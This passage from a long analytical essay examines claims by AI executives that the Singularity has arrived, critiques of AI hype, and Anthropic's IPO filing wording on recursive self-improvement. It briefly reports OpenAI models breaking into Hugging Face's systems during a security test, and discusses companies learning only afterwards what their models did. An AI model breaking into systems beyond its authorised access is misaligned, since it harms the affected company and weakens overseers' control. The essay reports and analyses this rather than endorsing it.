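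Most of that sum does not require an AI revolution. Altman assumed that company values would grow at their average rate over the past century, though he expected land values to rise somewhat faster than before as people came to understand what AI would change. The idea in his title is far more ambitious. He asked readers to imagine everything halving in price every two years, which would bring a $400,000 house down to $12,500 after ten years and about $390 after twenty. But land would become more expensive because its supply is fixed, and the cheap house in his example stands on land the buyer already owns.

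Altman's proposal would have taxed successful AI companies, including private ones once their revenue passed $1 billion, which makes it harder to read all of his essays as sales pitches. But it also assumed that AI would create enormous wealth to share. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, invited him to discuss the proposal with the tax expert Bill Gale and published the event as *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI*.

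Andreu Belsunces recounts in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion more, the largest funding round by any private technology start-up. The stated aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system that can match people across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

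Belsunces also cites reports that the two companies had agreed on a financial definition, under which AGI arrives when it has generated at least $100 billion in profits. This definition has a practical purpose, since a contract needs a threshold that lawyers can apply. But profits don't measure intelligence. A company could reach the threshold by selling a very popular program that was no more intelligent than its users, and even a machine more intelligent than Einstein could fall short if it lost money.

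In late May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, signed it alongside many academic researchers. Fisher and Severini record that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, responded in less than two weeks with proposals for the global governance of AI. He said the loudest alarm bells came from the developers themselves. Also in May, OpenAI said that superintelligence might be achievable within ten years, according to a list of such forecasts on Lockwood's personal website.

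Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published a memo called "Personal Superintelligence" on 30 July 2025. He wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses" of its AI systems improving themselves, slowly for now, and that superintelligence was "in sight". He gave no measurement of the improvement. He expected personal superintelligence to reach people through devices such as glasses, which Meta sells, whereas Good had expected the ultraintelligent machine to be the last invention people need ever make. Meta reported its quarterly results the same day as the memo. Earlier that summer it had agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive to run a new superintelligence laboratory. Investors and recruits were therefore an obvious audience for the memo.

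### A close reading of "The Gentle Singularity"

Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, opens, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In Vinge's version of the Singularity, the event horizon is the limit of what people can foresee. Altman can't mean that, because he describes the 2030s in some detail. People will still love their families and swim in lakes, he writes, while intelligence and energy become "wildly abundant". Perhaps he means that nobody can now turn back, just as nothing returns from a black hole. But he identifies no point at which stopping became impossible, and a company that trains its own models can presumably stop training them.

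In *Past the event horizon?*, Kahn (2025) took the phrase to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Altman's wording is more careful. He wrote that existing tools help researchers build better AI systems, and that this differs from a system rewriting its own code without human help but is still "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". By that standard, recursive self-improvement is decades old. In 1998, Damien Sullivan pointed out to Yudkowsky that engineers used each generation of chips to design the next.

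Towards the end, Altman describes progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This is true of exponential growth, but as with Kurzweil's curve, no point on it stands out as an event horizon. Altman also imagines researchers doing a decade's work in a year or a month, and speeding up to 10 or 120 times the old pace would put a sharp bend in the curve.

He defines neither the Singularity nor superintelligence. He comes closest when he says that the Singularity feels like wonders becoming routine and then becoming the minimum people expect, which also happened with antibiotics and air travel. He also says that ChatGPT is, "in some big sense", more powerful than any person in history, apparently because so many people use it every day.

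He is far more exact about electricity, and puts the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. He ends by promising intelligence "too cheap to meter". Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, made that phrase famous in 1954 when he predicted that people's children would have electricity on those terms, but household electricity is still metered.

The essay is vague enough that an investor can read it as saying the takeoff has started, while a nervous employee can read it as saying life will feel manageable. Zeff (2025), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will have ‘novel insights’ next year*, called it a classic example of Altman promoting AGI while playing down its arrival. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, in Faster, Please!, was sympathetic to the idea of a gentle transition, because important technologies have usually taken a while to raise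 productivity after leaving the laboratory.

Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) was harsher. It compared Altman's statements to "hustles" and summed up the essay, which nearly 600,000 people had read, as a claim that AI is all upside. That summary is a little unfair, because Altman did mention whole classes of jobs disappearing and the harm a small flaw could do when multiplied across so many users. Fortune (2026) recalled the essay in July 2026, when Altman said the Singularity had arrived.

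### Checking the dates

Altman's forecasts are easier to check than his metaphors. He wrote that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that can work out novel insights, and that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, called this a bold prediction, apart from the "may" and the loose terms. The table lists these forecasts with those in the 2021 essay and gives their status as of October 2026.

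| Altman's forecast | On an easy reading | On a demanding reading |
|---|---|---|
| By March 2026, programs read legal documents and give medical advice (2021 essay) | True: chatbots do both | Not yet true: lawyers and doctors still answer for most of the work |
| By 2031, programs do assembly-line work and perhaps become companions (2021 essay) | Partly true already: many people talk to AI companions | Open |
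| In 2026, systems "likely" work out novel insights (2025 essay) | True before he wrote it | Partly true, with the clearest cases in mathematics |
| In 2027, robots "may" do tasks in the real world (2025 essay) | True for decades | Open: no robot can do most household or manual jobs |

A month before the 2025 essay appeared, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. This was a small but new mathematical result, since the standard method, from 1969, needs 49. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI had solved one of Paul Erdős's open problems more or less on its own. The 2026 forecast has therefore come true in mathematics, although these results would fall short if "novel insights" meant a steady flow of discoveries across the sciences.

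Altman's robot forecast, as worded, can hardly be wrong. A robot arm was already unloading hot metal castings at a General Motors plant in 1961, and he wrote only that something "may" happen, which allows for its not happening. A forecast that a household robot on sale by December 2027 would cook, clean and do laundry in an unfamiliar home could have been proved wrong.

In Altman's favour, machines made new scientific discoveries sooner than he forecast in 2021, when he placed them in the decades after 2031. The cheap housing he predicted has not appeared. Zeff noted that Altman's essays often hint at what OpenAI is working on next. A chief executive who has seen unreleased systems knows things about next year that outsiders don't, so his forecasts for next year deserve more trust than his forecasts for 2035.

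### Warnings as advertising

In February 2021, Lee Vinsel, who studies science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology and turns them into warnings. In *You're Doing It Wrong*, Vinsel (2021) welcomed most of the growing criticism of technology but objected to this kind.

Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the term with the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint about a "mind-control ray". Meta would like investors to believe that its advertising can make people buy almost anything, and a critic who warns that Meta controls people's minds repeats that sales pitch as a warning. If the advertising works only slightly better than a billboard, the critic has helped the company and missed its actual faults, such as collecting too much personal data.

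Vice applied the idea to warnings that AI will kill everyone, saying they come from people who are selling something. In a 2024 essay summarized in NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel also complained about academics who publicly denounce the harms of technology and then study fashionable inventions that few people use yet.

Vinsel's concept of criti-hype is a useful warning, but it applies only once someone has shown that the claims are inflated. A geologist who warns that a volcano is about to erupt also accepts claims about the volcano's power, and that alone does not make the warning hype. To call the extinction statement criti-hype, a critic must first argue separately that AI could not cause extinction.

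The company signatories of the statement, which warned that AI might kill everyone, still deserve some suspicion, because signing required very little of them. Two months earlier the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, had published a letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) reports that 18 of 19 leading AI executives and investors did not sign the letter. The exception was Elon Musk, who was then setting up his own AI company.

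Both sides of the debate can be suspected of self-interest, however. As Fisher and Severini note, the investor Marc Andreessen accused some people who warn about AI of wanting regulation to protect their companies from start-ups. Andreessen's own firm invests in start-ups, so his argument is open to the same objection.

### Ideology and politics

In "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres grouped seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that shaping the far future is a leading moral priority. They argued that the race to build AGI grew out of these movements, and that the movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics, above all the hope of producing a superior kind of person.

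There are real links between people in the seven movements. For example, Yudkowsky, Hanson and Finney argued on the Extropians' mailing list. But people in these movements disagree about a great deal, including whether anyone should build AGI, and many effective altruists mainly give money to prevent malaria. The ancestry of an idea also doesn't settle whether a machine can design a better machine, just as the methods of statistics still work even though the field owes much to eugenicists.

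Gebru and Torres make another argument that does not depend on the family tree. Engineers test a product against a description of what it should do and under what conditions. An inspector can check a bridge against its load limit, for example. Nobody can write such a description for a system that should do everything, so nobody can show that it is safe. Gebru and Torres would prefer that developers build systems for defined purposes. This is a serious objection to AGI as an engineering project, and it becomes stronger if AGI turns out to be possible.

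Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) attacks a wider set of promises, including Mars colonies, mind uploading and superintelligence. He argues that technology billionaires like these futures because they turn every human problem into a technical one, make the growth of their companies look like a moral duty, and offer an escape from death. He is most convincing on Mars, where he can use physics. He points out that Earth would be a better place to live than Mars even after an asteroid strike like the one that killed the dinosaurs. His case against superintelligence is weaker. He doubts that intelligence is a single quantity a machine can keep increasing, and he stresses that exponential trends end. But Chalmers had already shown that the argument for superintelligence needs only one self-amplifying ability, and a trend that ends could do so either below or far above human ability.

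James O'Sullivan, who lectures in English and digital humanities at University College Cork, published the most directly political critique, *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, in December 2025. It describes boardrooms, parliamentary hearings and journalism in which people talk as though civilisation must reorganise itself around machines that do not exist. In his view, the people who present superintelligence as inevitable also present themselves as the only ones who can make it safe. He wants the public to decide what kinds of intelligence society builds, and thinks this matters more than whether superintelligence will emerge.

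His point about authority is convincing, since nobody elected Altman or Zuckerberg to build what Altman calls "a brain for the world". But the public still needs a forecast to make the decision itself, just as a town voting on a flood barrier needs to know how high the river is likely to rise. An international treaty to control superintelligence is urgent if the technology is five years away, but can wait if it is a century away.

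### "The AI Con"

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term for various kinds of automation, and that chatbots produce likely sequences of words without understanding them. Readers supply the meaning. On this view, optimists and people who fear extinction make the same mistake, because both treat a text generator as an early step toward a mind. Bender and Hanna recommend asking what a system automates, how its makers tested it and who benefits, and ridiculing grand claims.

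Those are good questions for a hospital or school about to buy software, but the claim about understanding is a weaker argument against the Singularity than it seems. Good's argument requires a machine that can design better machines, and a program that finds a faster training method speeds up AI research whether or not it understands what it has found. A critic would have to show that systems without understanding will fail at research tasks, and the recent mathematics makes that harder to argue. They may still fail at the parts of research that depend on judging which problems are worth solving.

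### Three academic studies

Belsunces gives the most detailed account of how the promises attract money. He calls AGI a case of "deep hype", which, unlike ordinary hype, makes promises that extend so far into an undefined future that nobody can check them now. If a company promises a new kind of insulin, people will find out when it doesn't work, but a company that promises general intelligence can always say it has not finished. Belsunces identifies nine uncertainties in statements by AGI's promoters. Four concern what the technology is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics.

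Venture capital is central to his explanation. Venture investors fund many risky companies in the hope that a few will grow enormously, so they can afford to back unlikely promises. A 5% chance of a hundredfold return pays back five times the stake on average, while a 90% chance of doubling the money pays back only 1.8 times. The investor will choose the long shot and encourage the founder to talk about the hundredfold outcome. Large investments in OpenAI are therefore weak evidence that investors think AGI is probable.

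Belsunces also cites Altman as an example of someone who profits from both the promise and the fear of AI. Altman co-founded Worldcoin, which offers people a digital identity and a financial network for an age of AI, and so sells protection against problems that OpenAI may help to create.

Belsunces describes his study as theoretical and does not explain how he chose the statements. He says that changes in predicted dates often reflect funding cycles, but the dates he lists come from different people talking about different things. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave even odds of AGI by 2028, while Altman spoke in 2024 of superintelligence in "a few thousand days". Showing that funding changes forecasts would require tracking individual forecasters before and after they raised money. Belsunces also places the pause letter just after Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023, although it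 came out in March, which undermines his account of how one event led to another. More seriously, he treats AGI as technically unfeasible when he calls it a fiction, so his study can't serve as evidence that AGI is a fiction.

Fisher and Severini compared the arguments of people who expect AI to transform society with those of sceptics. They found that the two camps disagree less about today's systems than about history: whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead anyone can forecast, and whether technology will keep growing exponentially. They argue that none of these questions currently has a scientific answer, and that those who are certain of a transformation bear more of the burden of argument.

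The critics are good at finding weak forecasts on both sides. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* relied on surveys of experts for its dates, but about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised, and people who expect AGI are more likely to attend those. In 2005 the sceptic Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%, but in the United States it has passed 92%.

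But they go too far in placing the whole dispute beyond measurement. They describe possible futures by whether innovations or bottlenecks grow faster, which resembles the comparison economists make with r, the returns to research. Existing estimates of r are poor, but a laboratory could improve them with experiments, and philosophers of history would have less to contribute to that part of the problem.

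Pérez-Urbina, at the University of Cambridge, tried to measure the rhetoric in 14 texts from 2017 to 2025, two each by seven executives and investors. He looked for a "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine", which he defined as an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. He labelled sentences, for instance as promising a utopia or as proposing a remedy that isn't technological. He then calculated a score for the doctrine and a score against it, adjusting the counts for length and giving some labels double weight. Adherence is the score for minus the score against, and balance is the smaller score divided by the total. A text with 10 points for and 5 against therefore has an adherence of 5 and a balance of one third.

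His main results were:

- Ten of the 14 texts combined a promise of utopia with the claim that technology is the main or inevitable cause of progress.
- In 13 of the 14, the writer acknowledged risks and then moved on to manage or excuse them in a way that favoured technology. Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" acknowledged none.
- Five of the seven authors had a higher adherence score in their later text. Google's Sundar Pichai went from slightly critical in 2020 to strongly favourable in 2025.
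- The authors differed widely. One text by Amodei, on Anthropic's safety policy, scored heavily against the doctrine.

This is the best evidence for the claim that executives' essays share a form, because readers can inspect the method and the result could have been different. It also counts against treating "Silicon Valley" as if everyone there held the same views. Two texts per author are too few to show that anyone changed his mind, and Pérez-Urbina warns that an author may have been writing for a different audience. The finding about risks is weaker than the number makes it seem, because almost any long essay by someone who builds AI will mention a danger and later a technical remedy.

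He collected the texts in March 2025, three months before "The Gentle Singularity" appeared, so the essay is a small test of the pattern, and it fits. Altman admits to "serious challenges" and proposes first solving the problem of making AI systems do what people really want, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. But he adds that society should decide the broad limits on how people use it.

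### A forecast of slow change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue against the Singularity forecast without appealing to anyone's motives. In "AI as Normal Technology", which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, they compared AI with electricity and the internet. They accept that AI may eventually change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but expect this to take decades.

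They distinguish four stages that enthusiasts tend to treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations then rearrange their work around them. The first stage can be very fast while the last stays slow. Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign buildings laid out around a central steam engine.

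Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, and doctors have good reason to wait. The American software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but when researchers checked it in a hospital, it missed two thirds of the cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. People today are far more powerful than their ancestors because they have better tools and institutions, though their brains are much the same. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect people who use AI to keep control of it, and they advise governments to make society more resilient instead of restricting who may build advanced systems. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, is also sceptical, on economic grounds. Fisher and Severini note that he limited his forecast of AI's effects to ten years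 and that his estimates were well below those of most other forecasters.

The argument from slow adoption is strong for hospitals, courts and factories, but weakest inside an AI laboratory, where people who build a better research tool can start using it the same afternoon without regulatory approval or a redesigned building. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that more research need not mean more progress. They observe that the number of AI papers had been doubling in less than two years while researchers concentrated on the same popular ideas. That may be right, but the dispute then returns to how much progress additional research produces and how much computing power is available. AI could transform its own development quickly and the rest of the economy slowly, at least for a few years, in which case both forecasts would be partly correct.

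### The defenders' replies

Defenders of the Singularity point out that the idea is older than the companies. This answers the claim, which Belsunces quotes from the AI Now Institute, that AGI is "purely a marketing term". Researchers used the term long before OpenAI made it popular. Mark Gubrud wrote of "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, and Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, whom Belsunces credits with the term, edited a book of that title in 2007. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Congress that outsiders often dismiss AGI as a marketing ploy while the engineers in large companies pursue it as "an entirely serious goal". This reply doesn't address the criticism from Gebru and Torres or from Becker, who stress the idea's long history and object to its content. It also doesn't rule out that companies are using an old idea to raise money now.

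The defenders also say that many of those who warn about AI have nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 over his fears about AI. Someone who gives up a good job to issue a warning is more credible than someone who issues it while raising capital. This is a good reply to Vice and Andreessen but not to Vinsel, whose complaint covers sincere critics as well as dishonest ones, because sincere people can share a mistake. Hinton has said that his concern comes partly from being "mildly depressed", and that optimists and pessimists differ more in mood than in technical opinion.

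The strongest reply is that people should judge forecasts of what machines can do by what the machines then do. This answers Bender and Hanna wherever they imply that a system cannot perform some task, because anyone can test the system on it. It also partly answers Belsunces's charge that nobody can check the promises, since some of Altman's dates have already arrived. But executives can rely on this reply only if their forecasts could prove false, and "may see the arrival of robots" is too vague for that. Good results would also not answer O'Sullivan's objection, because the public would still have had no vote on whether OpenAI should build a superintelligent machine, even if the company built one on the day it had promised.

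## Executives declare the Singularity, 2026

Altman wrote in 2025 that the takeoff had started. In 2026 he and other executives went further, saying the Singularity had arrived or was close. Several of their companies were selling shares to the public or preparing to, so critics could point to an obvious motive for these claims.

### From Musk to Pichai

Altman said "We're now, like, in the singularity" on the podcast *Relentless*, in an episode released on Saturday 25 July. He said that he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment over lunch "in a very not-serious way", according to ABC News. He also said that he had been waiting for it all his life and expected it to be "hugely positive".

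Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX competes with OpenAI in AI, had already said much the same, though accounts differ on when. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* dates his post on X to a few weeks before the podcast. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, cites January as an example and says Musk more or less said it the year before too. The two articles may refer to different posts, since Marcus complains that Musk says it all the time.

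In May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said only that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity". Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the Singularity and of conscious AI as speculative and "made up".

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, instead spoke of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system helps build a more capable successor. "We are pretty far from the end state of RSI," he said in an interview reported in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*, though he added that AI agents already worked alongside researchers to build new models. The newsletter article *2027*, by therandomarchivist, quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying on 14 October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". Two weeks later, Pichai said on an earnings call for Google's parent company, Alphabet, that he expected the next twelve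 months to bring "continued acceleration because of RSI", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

| Speaker | Date in 2026 | Claim | Commercial setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | January, and perhaps again in early summer | The Singularity has arrived | SpaceX listed its shares during the year |
| Hassabis | May | We are in its foothills | Google sells AI services |
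| Altman | 25 July | We are in it | OpenAI had filed confidentially in June to list its shares |
| Huang | Summer | Such talk is made up | Nvidia sells chips to AI companies |
| Pichai | 28 October | Self-improvement will keep speeding up progress for a year | Alphabet was reporting its results to investors |

Huang also has a commercial interest, though it is less clear which view serves it. Belief in a Singularity would help him sell chips, which makes his dismissal of it a little more credible. But frightened governments might restrict those chips, so he also has a reason to calm them.

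Pichai's two statements are consistent if self-improvement can be partial, with people still doing some of the work. As evidence, he said that teams working on Google's browser, advertising and search products had used the company's Gemini 4 Argon model to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. That is a useful gain, but a better browser doesn't help design the next AI model.

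### Altman's claim against three definitions

Altman did not say which Singularity he meant, so his claim has to be compared with the definitions other people have given.

Marcus quotes Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine and calls the idea that AI has reached it "laughable". He tests the idea against ten tasks from a bet he made 18 months earlier with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, and counts at most two that current systems can do. Marcus is grading his own bet, as Kurzweil graded his own forecasts. But Good's definition requires success at everything, so today's systems would fall short even if graded generously.

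Altman's own forecasts also fall well short of Good's machine, which would surpass people at everything. According to Mint, he had predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence in most fields by 2030, and that it could eventually do 30% to 40% of the tasks people now do at work.

Altman's claim fits Vinge's definition better, and his date falls within Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030. One of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence was a large computer network that "wakes up" together with its users, and a laboratory where researchers work with thousands of AI agents slightly resembles this. But Vinge thought people would then have to discard their old models of the world, while Altman was confident enough in his own model to promise that the result would be "awesome for the world".

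Companies also still plan as though they can foresee the next few years. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, according to ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026). Signing those contracts would be rash without some idea of what computing power will be worth when payment is due.

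By Kurzweil's definition, Altman declared the Singularity 19 years early, and neither the computing power nor the merger with machines that Kurzweil expected by 2045 has arrived. If Altman meant only that technology is improving exponentially, he was right, but that has been true throughout his life.

The most charitable reading is that Altman meant the beginning of a process in which AI systems have started to help build their successors and will do more of the work each year. That is close to what Hassabis said in May. Marcus calls Hassabis's word "foothills" safer, and it is, partly because it is so hard to check. It would fit a Singularity that arrives soon, much later or never, and Hassabis did not say how far away it was.

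### Frozen models, uneven abilities and the off switch

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, argued in an article carried by DT Next that Altman's systems have neither of the features in Vinge's definition. As they read him, a Singularity needs machines that improve themselves over and over, and machine intelligence that exceeds the human kind. (Vinge's own version was broader, since he also allowed for superhuman people.)

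On self-improvement, Riemer and Peter point out that a language model stops learning once its training ends. That July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Riemer and Peter write that the models learned nothing from the break-in. To make them more capable, OpenAI would need another training run, with new data that people had selected and tens of thousands of specialised chips.

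This is accurate, but Good's argument doesn't require a machine to change itself. A frozen model that writes a better training program for its successor still contributes to the feedback loop. Riemer and Peter make a stronger argument when they say that people start and direct every such loop. They accept that models generate training data and write code, so the remaining dispute is about how much of the work people still do.

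They also reject the comparison of human and machine intelligence because "there is no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". AI systems draft contracts better than nearly everyone and fail at things any child can do. This is a good argument against the claim that AI is now simply smarter than people, but a weaker one against Good, who compared machines and people one activity at a time. If a machine did better in every activity, it would clearly be ahead even without a single scale.

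Marcus considers another common definition, in which technological growth accelerates beyond human control. He replies that people can still "perfectly well shut this stuff off" and that the main reason they don't is greed. OpenAI's pauses in training later that year support his claim that people can stop, since they show that a company can halt at least part of its own work. His point about greed is close to Vinge's view that nobody would prevent the Singularity because the advantages of automation would be too great to give up. Marcus and Vinge may therefore disagree mainly about whether to call a process uncontrollable when people could stop it but won't.

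The Hugging Face break-in is poor evidence for a Singularity, as Marcus and the Sydney professors Riemer and Peter all say. Marcus stresses that a person launched the test and that OpenAI's ordinary safeguards would have prevented the intrusion. Riemer and Peter blame "a gross failure of security governance", and getting past weak security doesn't require exceptional intelligence. Still, a company that finds out afterwards what its models have done has less control over them than Marcus's point about an off switch implies.

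He also cites what he calls the Klarna effect, in which employers boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hire people again. This is a reason to doubt that AI can already do most office work. It is weaker evidence about AI research, where the user of a new tool is often the person who built it.

### A horizon nobody notices

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a different difficulty in remarks to Business Insider, quoted by The Week, when he compared the Singularity to falling into a black hole. At some moment the traveller passes the event horizon and can never return, yet "everything still seems the same as before".

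A traveller would indeed feel nothing on crossing the horizon of a large enough black hole. If the Singularity is similar, critics cannot refute Altman just by pointing out that life goes on much as usual. But Altman can't have felt the crossing either, so the excitement of working at OpenAI is no evidence that it has happened. A traveller who knew the black hole's mass could calculate where the horizon was, so it makes sense to look for something measurable that would show whether the Singularity has happened.

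Bostrom used "horizon" to mean a point of no return, not Vinge's limit on foresight. A society could pass one without the other. For example, it might lose the ability to stop a slow rise in sea level but still predict the results quite well. Robert Szczerba, a technology executive whose *Forbes* article The Week also quotes, was referring to the point of no return when he wrote that there was "no evidence" of a runaway cycle beyond human control. If Bostrom is right, that lack of evidence is less reassuring than it sounds.

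Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but did not say that the crossing had happened. He thought that current systems lacked the ability to keep learning, and compared them to a brilliant, well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

### What a company says when investors can sue

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the document an American company must file before selling shares to the public. It made the filing public on 26 October. By then some investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs*.

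On 2 November Anthropic filed an amended version with new wording about self-improvement. According to Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تقر في وثيقة الاكتتاب بقربها من الذكاء الاصطناعي المحسِّن لنفسه*, the company said that, based on its internal estimates and expectations for its next models, it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress caused by AI. The definition comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Anthropic added that it had not found that any current model had crossed this threshold.

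In the same section, Anthropic admitted that it had recognised one large acceleration in its own development only after it happened, and that this could happen again. It also said it did not expect to be able to safely use its Claude models to design and build their successors without meaningful human oversight, and it promised to keep people involved for the foreseeable future.

These statements carry more legal risk than anything Altman said on a podcast. If a registration statement contains an important falsehood or omits an important fact, people who bought the shares and lost money can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Investors who sue over an executive's spoken remarks generally have to show that he knew they were misleading or was reckless about it. American courts also tend to excuse vague optimism, such as "We're now, like, in the singularity."

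Some statements in a prospectus are less trustworthy than others, however, because the law punishes companies more for omitting a risk than for being too pessimistic. Suppose a company's lawyers see a 1% chance of an event that would cost $1 billion in damages if the company had failed to mention it. Leaving it out costs $10 million on average, and adding a paragraph costs almost nothing, so they will add the paragraph even if they think the event very unlikely. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. The 93 pages in Anthropic's filing are therefore weak evidence of how likely the company thinks any of those risks is.

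Anthropic also had a particular reason to mention extinction. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, had publicly put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10% (Fortune, 2026). The website The State of AI pointed out that if the company had played down the danger, investors could have quoted one of its own senior researchers against it. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and raised the question of how the lawyers would word it.

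Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic worded its warnings quite mildly. He found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and mostly treated the problem of making AI systems do what people want as an ordinary one, as though it wished to sound like a normal company. He also noted that its core business plan was to "close the loop" of recursive self-improvement, and that it expected to lose to its rivals otherwise. Anthropic therefore presents self-improvement to investors as both a serious danger and its plan for beating competitors.

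The sentence about the threshold is still some evidence that Anthropic is close to it. Suppose a listener starts with a 10% estimate that it is. If the company would include the sentence with 95% probability when close, and 50% when not close because its lawyers might want it anyway, the estimate should rise to about 17%. The factual statements deserve more trust than the warnings about what may happen, because a court could find the factual statements false. A company trying only to excite investors would be unlikely to volunteer that no current model had crossed the threshold, or that it had been slow to notice its own acceleration.

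The prospectus is better evidence than the podcast, but it supports a smaller claim. Anthropic said that AI might soon speed up its research dramatically. That could happen without research continuing to accelerate, if each further improvement became hard enough to find.

### "If AI can wipe out civilization"

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued in October that warnings of extinction help to sell AI. Seymour had argued in the magazine *Jacobin* in September that such warnings are a sales pitch. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* made an earlier version of the argument, discussing Anthropic's and OpenAI's warnings alongside the record sums the companies were raising.

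Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, argues that companies that want to be among the most valuable in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could kill everyone. He jokes that "if AI can wipe out civilization", a customer can trust it with office email. He recalls that AI leaders issued very similar warnings in March 2023, before hundreds of billions of dollars in further investment.

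Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, had insisted that his colleagues' fear of AI was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio does not accuse anyone of lying, but replies that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising, "intentional or not". Cruder versions of this argument are weaker because they depend on knowing what executives privately believe. His argument is closely related to Vinsel's idea of criti-hype, but Serazio allows that the danger may be real.

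The claim that fear of extinction helps sell AI needs evidence. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and reports themes that include empowerment and efficiency. The commercials he describes offer help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies. If the companies believed that fear of extinction sold software to the public, they would presumably use it in their advertisements, but customers choosing an email assistant mostly want one that follows instructions.

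The argument is more plausible for investors, who may pay for a powerful technology before anyone knows how to use it, but the evidence is mixed. Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research said that "model misbehavior" raised doubts about whether AI companies could grow as planned, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Investors had already seen Anthropic's leaked warnings about risks to humanity when they valued it at around $2 trillion. The Straits Times reports that some cut this to $1.5 trillion in October, after the company disclosed financial details at an investor event, so the financial details seem to have influenced them more than the warnings.

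Promises of self-improvement don't reliably impress investors either. Alphabet's shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading on the day Pichai predicted a year of acceleration (Huamani, 2026, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*). Revenue had missed forecasts, so the fall doesn't show that his prediction did any harm, but the prediction clearly didn't make up for the disappointing revenue.

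Serazio's argument also fits Altman's podcast remark badly, because Altman was promoting hope. On the same podcast he called some other companies' visions "quite terrifying" and promised to push against them. He didn't name the companies, but Mint reported the remark alongside warnings from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Altman was therefore using the Singularity to distinguish OpenAI from its competitors, a familiar kind of marketing. Critics who count both his reassurance and Amodei's alarm as sales pitches need to explain what an executive who wasn't selling anything would have said.

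### Pauses, a shelved model and a letter

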